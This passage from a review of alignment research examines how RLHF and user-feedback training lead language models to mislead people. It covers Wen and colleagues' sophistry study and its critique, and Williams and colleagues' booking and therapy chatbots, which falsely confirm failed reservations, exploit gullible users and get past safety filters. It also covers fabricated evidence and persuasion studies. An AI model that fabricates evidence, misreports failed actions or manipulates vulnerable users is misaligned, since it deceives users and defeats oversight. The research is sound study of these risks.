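Like the reward in the code task, a cheap labeller who can't check a claim may approve it whether or not it is true. Suppose she approves every correct answer and a share w of invented ones, but never an admission of failure. A model that can solve 40% of the questions and admits failure on the rest wins approval 40% of the time. If w is 50%, the model would do better by inventing every answer. Harder questions lower the model's success rate and probably raise w, since they are usually harder for the labeller too. In the extreme case, such as a reading test whose passages are cut too short to contain the answer, honest work can hardly succeed.

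The labeller's position may be worse than this comparison suggests. The models in the code and Datalog tasks gave their verdict first, so they had to commit before finding out whether they could solve the problem. A reasoning model can try to solve the problem first and invent an answer only if it fails. In the example, the labeller would approve its answers 70% of the time (the 40% it gets right and half of the other 60%), more often than if it were always honest or always invented an answer. Raising p reduces how often such a model needs to invent an answer, but it never makes admitting failure the better choice.

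Human approval also depends on style. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewarding confident answers regardless of correctness among the causes of overconfidence, though as a general explanation, not a new experimental result. In the code task, a bluff earned 0.3 however the model phrased it, so only honest attempts could improve. When people judge the answers, the model might also learn to write more convincing false ones, which would raise w. Honest attempts and bluffs could then both improve, and the experiments don't indicate which would win.

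Bottman and Oblomkov also chose to reward unproved claims. They had an exact checker for the puzzles and hidden tests for the code, but withheld both to see what would happen. Their results therefore show the effect of rewarding false claims more than honest attempts, but not how often human labellers create that situation. That depends on the wrongful approval rate (w in the example), which has to be measured in tests with people.

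## Tests with human evaluators under time limits

Wen and colleagues measured this rate in a study published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They gave paid evaluators a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, using answers that language models wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers chose tasks with known solutions, so they could tell whether training had made the models better at the tasks or only more convincing.

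Wen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of models that learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) had already tested trained models on human judges with limited time, but deception was one of its training goals. Its researchers trained a model to write flawed solutions that a smaller model would accept. As training went on, the flaws became subtler and people judged the solutions less accurately. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether people would also become easier to fool when the developer wanted only correct answers.

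### Reading questions and programs

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

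The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithm problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2, from Meta, answered the reading questions after learning from 531 example arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs after learning from 2,148 example solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO, using three different rewards:

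- A task-specific reward model for reading learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The people who gave these verdicts had no time limit.
- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

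The programming reward simulates evaluators who are short on time. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For programming, they hired 20 annotators, mainly students, and kept 10. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the average crowd worker.

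Readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument, which is enough time to read about a fifth of an average passage or look for one or two quotations. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the trained model or the starting model.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For reading questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. For programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at partial confidence, $1 or $2 for a wrong verdict, and $2 for "unsure".

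The payment scheme for the programming task encourages overconfidence. Someone with no idea whether a program works would earn an average of $5 by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing cautiously and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as probabilities. But the scheme was the same for both models, so it alone cannot explain a difference between them.

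### More approval for wrong answers

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Wrongful approval rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
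| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time on the reading questions. Each question had only two options, so they did worse than random guessing.

The table also shows roughly which answers received the extra approvals. If correctness stays the same, each extra approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. In programming, approval and error rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers (10.8% of all answers) and fewer right ones (4.8%).

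Wen and colleagues calculated the wrongful approval rate only on questions that both models got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer. This leaves about 100 questions per setup. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points, so all three increases are too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the increases don't come from just a few gullible people. The programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), as one would expect with ten evaluators. A bigger weakness is that each setup compares only one trained model with its starting point. Feng and colleagues ran one procedure 20 times and showed how much a model's honesty can vary by chance.

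Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and wrongful approval rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On reading questions, the arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, presumably because the reward depended only on the choice of answer. On programs, evaluators' confidence matched correctness better than before. So reinforcement learning did not by itself make wrong answers much more convincing. However, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* found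 that rewarding only correctness produced solutions that people with limited time struggled to evaluate.

### How the wrong answers got through

One reading question asks what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do. Both the starting model and the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a vague argument about publication fees. The trained model produced long quotations, with named economists and figures in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator approved the trained model's answer, citing the statistics. The figures are about the British, American and Australian economies, not publishers' income, so they would not support the answer even if they were real.

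Both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model was more consistent. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that a quotation was real did not expose the error.

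In one programming example, the starting model put the central step of its program in a separate function called "check", where an evaluator could see the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead. This made it harder to read, so the evaluator wrote tests with simple inputs and approved the program when it passed all of them. The program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

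These are selected cases, but the measurements are consistent with them. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also seemed less likely to contain lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, and evaluators often looked for such lines first.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what evaluators would test. A simpler explanation is that the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and evaluators also wrote easy tests. A program that handles easy inputs passes both, whether or not the model has learned anything about evaluators. This explains the unreadable code less well, because the reward did not depend on readability.

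### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "U-sophistry" (U for "unintended"). They contrast it with "I-sophistry", misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately induce through the reward, the training examples or the prompt. In earlier studies, for instance, researchers told a model to deceive people, trained one to write vulnerable code when its prompt contained a trigger, or designed rewards for a model to exploit.

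The distinction between induced and unintended deception matters because sceptics can dismiss induced deception as something that would not arise in normal training. Methods developed on induced deception may also fail on the unintended kind. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They therefore emphasise that they used what they call "standard, innocuous practices". The main criticism of the study is that its reading experiments did not use such practices.

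### What the models could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenge the study on the basis of its published code. They posted the critique in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training with annotators.

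They originally wanted to extend the study to AI labellers, and began by repeating the reading experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

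When Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. That is about a tenth of the average passage length and far below Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be settled from the text that remained.

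An honest policy could therefore hardly improve. If it answered 12% of the questions from the text and guessed the rest, it would be right about 56% of the time. It might do a little better, because some wrong options sound implausible even without the passage. Even so, it is much less surprising that correctness did not rise than it looks in the original paper. The policy was like a model whose tasks are too hard for honest attempts to earn much reward.

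The reward models had even less information because they were not given any of the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific model was also trained without passages, so it could learn the style of arguments that people had approved but not how to check them.

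Wen and colleagues told the critics that judges in the earlier experiment, which supplied the human verdicts, had not seen the full passages either. But in some versions of that experiment, two models helped the judges by arguing for opposite answers, and a tool marked which quotations came from the passage. The reward model in the new study had neither kind of help.

The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. It cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in about 30 to 35% of cases, and limited the model's programs to the same length. The limit on programs could have encouraged dense code and may explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, but they would be surprised if the two limits accounted for most of its result.

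### Repeating the experiment with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes to the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. To make room for it, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then defending its choice.

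Accuracy rose with the training reward, from about 49% to 72%, which was the opposite of the original result. The policy also favoured one letter less heavily.

To find out how much of this came from the full passages, they ran an ablation, a test that removes one change and keeps the others. They cut the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text matters a great deal for whether the policy can learn to answer correctly. But the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. This contradicts the critique's own summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text.

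Chandna and colleagues did not test the newer model and the new prompts separately, so either could have made the difference. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a modest change of model or prompt. The prompts may have mattered more than a simple change of wording would, because they describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If the checker was still in place during the ablation, the reward model could have spotted invented quotations without seeing the passage, and one of the original policy's most effective tricks would have stopped working.

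The newer model is a less satisfying explanation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models, which are newer than Llama 3.1, purely to change the beliefs of a simulated reader. With a stubborn reader, the 8-billion-parameter model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86, and by step 100 of training nearly all its attempts used false information. A newer model can evidently learn to fabricate when its reward doesn't depend on the truth. But no people took part, and the training rewarded persuasion directly, which is a much stronger incentive than a general preference for good answers.

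The ablation also defines reward hacking narrowly, as training reward rising while accuracy falls. This excludes a policy that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported in their human study. Even without reward hacking in this sense, the answers could still have become more misleading to people.

Chandna and colleagues did not use human evaluators, so their re-run could not test whether the policy fooled people. Like the original paper, they describe fooling the reward model as an important first step towards fooling people. But a policy can become more accurate and more persuasive at once. Suppose half its answers are right at first and evaluators approve 47% of the wrong ones, so 23.5% of all its answers are wrong but approved. If accuracy then rises to 72% and wrongful approval to 70%, that share falls to about 20%. Users would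 be slightly better off overall, even though each wrong answer would be harder to catch. The re-run's results can't show whether wrongful approval would rise, as in this example, or fall.

The researchers studied one of the three setups, and each run took about three days on eight data-centre graphics chips. They did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, but it also scored arguments without access to the passage, and they see no reason why it would avoid the problem.

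### The reply and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They also defend the shortened inputs as common in popular training software. They say the largest laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid shortening inputs, but many other companies do not.

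They also deny that they induced the deception, since they never told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using a reward a model can exploit doesn't make the result intended, or the same would be true of most training on human preferences. They now describe the study as a "model organism", a system researchers build to display a problem so they can study it, and add that intention is a matter of degree.

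The reply is persuasive about what the study intended, but much less persuasive about whether its setup was realistic. A hurried labeller can still look up a quotation in the passage, as the study's evaluators could, but a reward model without the passage cannot check anything. It is therefore weaker than the labellers it is supposed to represent. The human judges whose verdicts were used for the task-specific model also had no time limit. And simulating hurried labellers doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy.

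The paper also made this hard for readers to judge. A table in its appendix does not list the passage among the task-specific reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that both models received the whole passage.

The human results hold despite the critique, because the evaluators had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The missing text helps explain why the policy learned to be persuasive, but not why people believed it. The study's most valuable finding is that tricks learned against the reward model also worked on people, since a trick that fools a small model might have looked absurd to a person.

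The comparison run, which rewarded true correctness, also limits how much the shortened passages can explain. If that run used the same shortened passages, its policy still became more accurate and did not become nearly as misleading. The missing text would then be harmful mainly when the reward can't detect fabrication.

The programming result is stronger evidence about ordinary training than the reading results, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward matched evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. However, it comes from one small model and ten evaluators, and the reward was a formula rather than a reward model fitted to human labels. The reading results show what a model can learn from a reward based on too little information. Developers can create such a reward by accident, but the wrongful approval rates of 65% and 70% are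 not sound estimates for cases where developers give their models the necessary information.

### Later studies with people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how people respond to persuasive models or to AI assistance. None measured wrongful approval before and after ordinary preference training, so they can't settle the dispute, but they are relevant to parts of it.

The largest study tests whether a reward model trained on some people's reactions also works on others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. For each turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest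 predicted effect.

Using the reward model to choose among candidate replies increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 percentage points on average. For the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The reward model also led the open models to make a larger number of factual claims. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

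These results support the idea that a reward based on human reactions can favour answers that change new people's opinions and contain more errors. However, the researchers wanted persuasion, so this is the intended kind of sophistry. They also measured changes of opinion, which can happen for good reasons. Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, the participants weren't trying to identify wrong answers.

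A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect from preference optimisation. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. They tested persuasion by showing political texts to 835 Americans. Training on persuasive arguments produced 0.30 standard deviations more attitude change than the conspiracy stage alone. Training on the pairs added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

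The last stage used a variant of DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and Cundy and Gleave's policies learned less about evasion from DPO than from GRPO. The result is therefore weak evidence about on-policy methods such as PPO, which Wen and colleagues used. But it shows that training on preferences for persuasive text does not always make a model noticeably more persuasive.

Other experiments varied what evaluators saw. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated factual claims with help from an AI fact-checker, for claims where the AI was not very confident. Some forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right but also did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not change significantly on the others (61.5% to 64.0%).

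*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when participants saw an AI model's two leading answers. They did much better on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve meaningfully on those it had got wrong. On a subset of questions where the model had low confidence, seeing its output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers did not find this asymmetry when participants instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer.

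The rate at which evaluators approve wrong answers probably depends on how the answer is presented to them, as well as on the model's training. Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw an argument for only one option, which makes judging difficult. An argument for the other option, or a tool for checking quotations, might have lowered the rate both before and after training.

Evaluators' expectations may matter too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people judge an AI system that they know is usually right. Wen and colleagues' reading model was wrong about half the time, so an evaluator who trusted it by default would soon have had reason to doubt it. With a current model that is right 95% of the time, an evaluator can sensibly save effort by approving almost everything, but will then approve nearly every wrong answer.

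## Training on users' ratings

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find wrong answers, but a user who presses thumbs-up in a chat app is mostly recording whether she liked the reply. She may have asked because she didn't know the answer, and she usually votes before acting on it, so a false answer that pleases her gets the same vote as a true one. Companies want these votes anyway because they are free, keep arriving, and measure users' satisfaction, which keeps them as customers.

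Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also point out that a model has more information about a user than about an annotator. When annotators judge its answers, the model normally has no information about them, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With a user, the model has the conversation so far and may have notes the app stored from earlier ones, so it can learn what works on people like her.

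*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots for a live product, describes how developers fitted models to predict real users' thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the main reward model about which version of the chatbot was better, but they were unsuitable as a training reward. Users tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery. They also tended to skip the vote when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to vote on the concrete answer that followed. As a result, the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions, even though a question may be the honest response when the chatbot lacks information. The developers kept the predictor only for ranking sampled answers.

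### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues wanted to know how far a model would go for good ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and put it in four settings:

- In therapy chats, users describe a problem such as gambling or drinking and want encouragement to continue.
- In booking chats, users ask for a table, ticket, flight or hotel room, and the booking tool always fails.
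- In advice chats, users wonder whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users ask loaded questions that reveal their own views.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another copy of Llama played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice chats, where GPT-4o-mini did so. In each round of training, the policy had a batch of conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then updated the policy on these examples before the next round.

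Because every round used new answers, the policy could build on behaviour that users had just rated highly. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations also speeds up learning. If 1% of conversations contain a lie that users rate above everything else, those conversations make up 16% of the thumbs-up examples. This may be why harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though new behaviour arises only through random sampling.

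### A failed booking reported as a success

In one booking chat, a user wants a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant queries the reservation system and gets back an error message that includes an instruction not to provide false information. The user doesn't see the query or the error. After training, the assistant describes the evening as romantic and tells the user it has booked the table.

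The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. A false confirmation pleased them because they could not check it until they reached the restaurant. The tiny example of the installation log that omits failures has the same hidden-information problem, but this case involves a language model.

Before training, almost none of the model's answers in this setting were problematic. After training, it typically hid the error and claimed success. Williams and colleagues show these rates in a bar chart but don't give the percentages. They also describe two other ways the trained model avoided mentioning the failure. Sometimes it questioned the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details.

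Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training. Some of the behaviour spread between settings. A Llama model trained only on the advice chats consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on those.

### Learning which users to exploit

No customer of the booking assistant can see the error, but in the therapy chats, many real users would prefer a therapist who told them to stop gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. The app's stored notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

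Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. In a demonstration, the researchers gave the trained model the same message twice, from a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife, and changed only his character traits. The model praised the independent chef for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

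An example shows why the share of gameable users can be so low. Suppose they make up 2% of users and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 8. A model that can't tell the groups apart averages 7.92 by always giving sound advice and 3.12 by always encouraging, so always encouraging earns a higher average only if more than half of users are gameable. A model that can tell them apart averages 8.02 by encouraging gameable users and giving the others sound advice. Its average is only 0.1 points higher than with sound advice for everyone, but its rating from each gameable user is five points higher. In a forum post about the paper, the researchers suggest that the absolute number of conversations with gameable users matters more than their share. If so, a company with millions of users could get enough training examples from a tiny minority.

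The notes made recognition easy, so the team also tried less obvious cues, with half the users gameable:

- When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to exploit the right group faster than when the notes called its members gullible. The word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.
- When the notes were gone and the messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to separate the groups after one message but managed it after two.
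- When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the user's next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

These runs show that a model doesn't need an explicit label, but not that it could find a 2% minority from subtle cues. The last case suggests that the model would lose reward when it misjudged a user.

### Why average-case tests miss it

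If a model misleads only the 2% of users who are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two with such users on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests can miss the behaviour entirely because their prompts lack the notes about the user that trigger it.

Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. The quiz test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's accuracy. The feedback test measures how much a user's attitude to a piece of work changes the model's assessment of it. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

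| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The booking model had learned to lie about failed reservations, but its scores were the same as before training. The model that exploited 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model.

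A commenter on the forum post proposed running the tests with each user's stored notes included. The researchers expected this to reveal some but not all of the harmful behaviour, at a manageable cost. It would work best where the behaviour is blatant, as in the therapy chats. For the booking assistant, a tester would need a task in which a tool call fails, and access to the call's result.

### Safety data and filters

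Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into each round of KTO, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it produced the best test scores in the table. The model could evidently learn to behave well on the kind of prompts found in safety data and tests while still exploiting the users who rewarded it. A developer who relied on the test scores would conclude that the safety examples had worked.

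Filtering the conversations before training helped more. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and could veto its use as a training example. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that turned vetoed answers into negative examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best, and the model learned to get past them.

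In the therapy and political chats, the filter detected most harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. According to the forum post, the remaining examples still gave slightly more indulgent answers better ratings than slightly firmer ones, and the model extrapolated from this to extreme answers that it had never been rewarded for. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Removing the worst examples is not enough if the ratings of the rest consistently favour more indulgent answers.

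The filter failed differently in the booking chats, where it blocked the lies but not the attempts to talk users out of booking. In one chat, the user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The ticket tool failed. The original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After ordinary training on ratings, the model claimed to have found a pass for $50. After training with the filter, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer before buying.

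The last answer leaves the user unaware that the assistant tried and failed. It contains no obvious falsehood and doesn't contradict the error message, so it would not count as deception under the narrow definition used for DolusChat. Williams and colleagues had not made such answers especially hard for the filter to detect. Its input included the error, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. As with the lies that passed Cundy and Gleave's detector, training produced the kind of misleading answer that the filter was worst at detecting.

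### How much the simulation can show

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and their instructions sometimes came close to dictating the result. For example, gameable users in the overspending chats wanted the chatbot "to affirm their decision to overspend", so it is unsurprising that training on their ratings produced a chatbot that did. Two other findings are more informative because the instructions did not dictate them. The model could confine this behavior to a small group of users, and safety data did not prevent it.

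The booking ratings required less scripting. The simulated user's instructions asked for a rating from the user's point of view and added that she "doesn't like errors", which is true of most customers. The assistant's instructions are a bigger concern, because they asked it to ensure that users had a great experience and stated that a user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. They also told it not to give ticket details without a successful tool call, so the lies broke an explicit rule. But without the hint about hidden errors, a model might have taken longer to learn to lie.

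The tool also failed every time, so honest work could never lead to a booking. With a tool that usually works, the policy would have far fewer failures to lie about. The ratings were also cleaner than real ones, because a simulated user scored every conversation, whereas most real users don't vote and some vote for reasons unrelated to the answer. And since the simulated user was usually the same model as the policy, some of the tricks may work on Llama but not on people.

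Williams and colleagues concede that their settings are partly unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Their main reply is that a small minority of exploitable users is enough. This is persuasive for the therapy chats, since some people surely reward encouragement they will regret. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their account but doesn't establish that the training was responsible. An experiment with real users would be more convincing, but it would mean deliberately training a chatbot on feedback that might make it harmful to them.

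### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

The anniversary couple would give a very different rating after arriving at the restaurant. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying the rating until then removes the reward for deception.

In the main setting, a shop's chatbot knows the prices and features of three products, and a customer has to ask it about them. She might insist on a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement. If the product meets it, her utility is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price she paid, so the best possible purchase is worth 1.

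If the chatbot truthfully rules out all three televisions, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely promises 8K, she buys one and expects a utility of up to 1, but actually gets −1. An immediate rating favours the lie and a later one favours the truth. In symbols, the two ratings estimate

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

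where s is the state of the world, U(s) is the utility that follows from it given what the customer does, b is her belief after the conversation, and P is a prediction made without reading the conversation. The chatbot can change b by making claims, but it can't change P. Its claims still affect what she buys, which is what makes honest advice worth rewarding.

Since waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes harmful, Liang and colleagues simulated them. Llama-3.1-70B played a customer, chose a product, learned whether the product met the customer's requirement, and then compared the service of two chatbots. In a control version, it compared them right after the conversation. Training on the immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero, while training on the later ratings raised both satisfaction and utility.

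The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each had a shopping task with a set requirement. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Average result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
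| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one chatbot was much worse for them. This is stronger evidence about users than the simulated ratings alone. Training used DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, with no detector to evade, so the policy only had to learn that optimistic claims win them. But simulated customers supplied all the training labels. Because the human study did not include the untrained model, it shows that the timing of the ratings made a large difference, but not how much training on immediate ratings worsened the chatbot.

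Later ratings help only if the outcome exposes the deception. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. The filtered booking assistant similarly steered the user away from the film festival, and a user who stays at home never discovers that the ticket tool failed.

### Models tuned to win an audience

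Sales and votes are also ratings of a sort, and here too people usually choose before they know the consequences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the version most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

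GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content before and after training. These are the shares of messages it flagged for the text-feedback method.

| Flagged content | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
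| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone case. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

The paper's summary gives relative increases, which make some of these changes look larger than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40%, but that is an increase from about 9 pitches to 13 on a test set of 1,024 products. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. The clearest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to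 49. For Llama, that number fell from about 80 to 57 while its posts became more popular, so greater popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). Its pitches therefore appealed to real people as well as simulated customers, but the test didn't measure whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular. Most of the gain must have come from something else, because under 3% of Llama's pitches were flagged as misleading.

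### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

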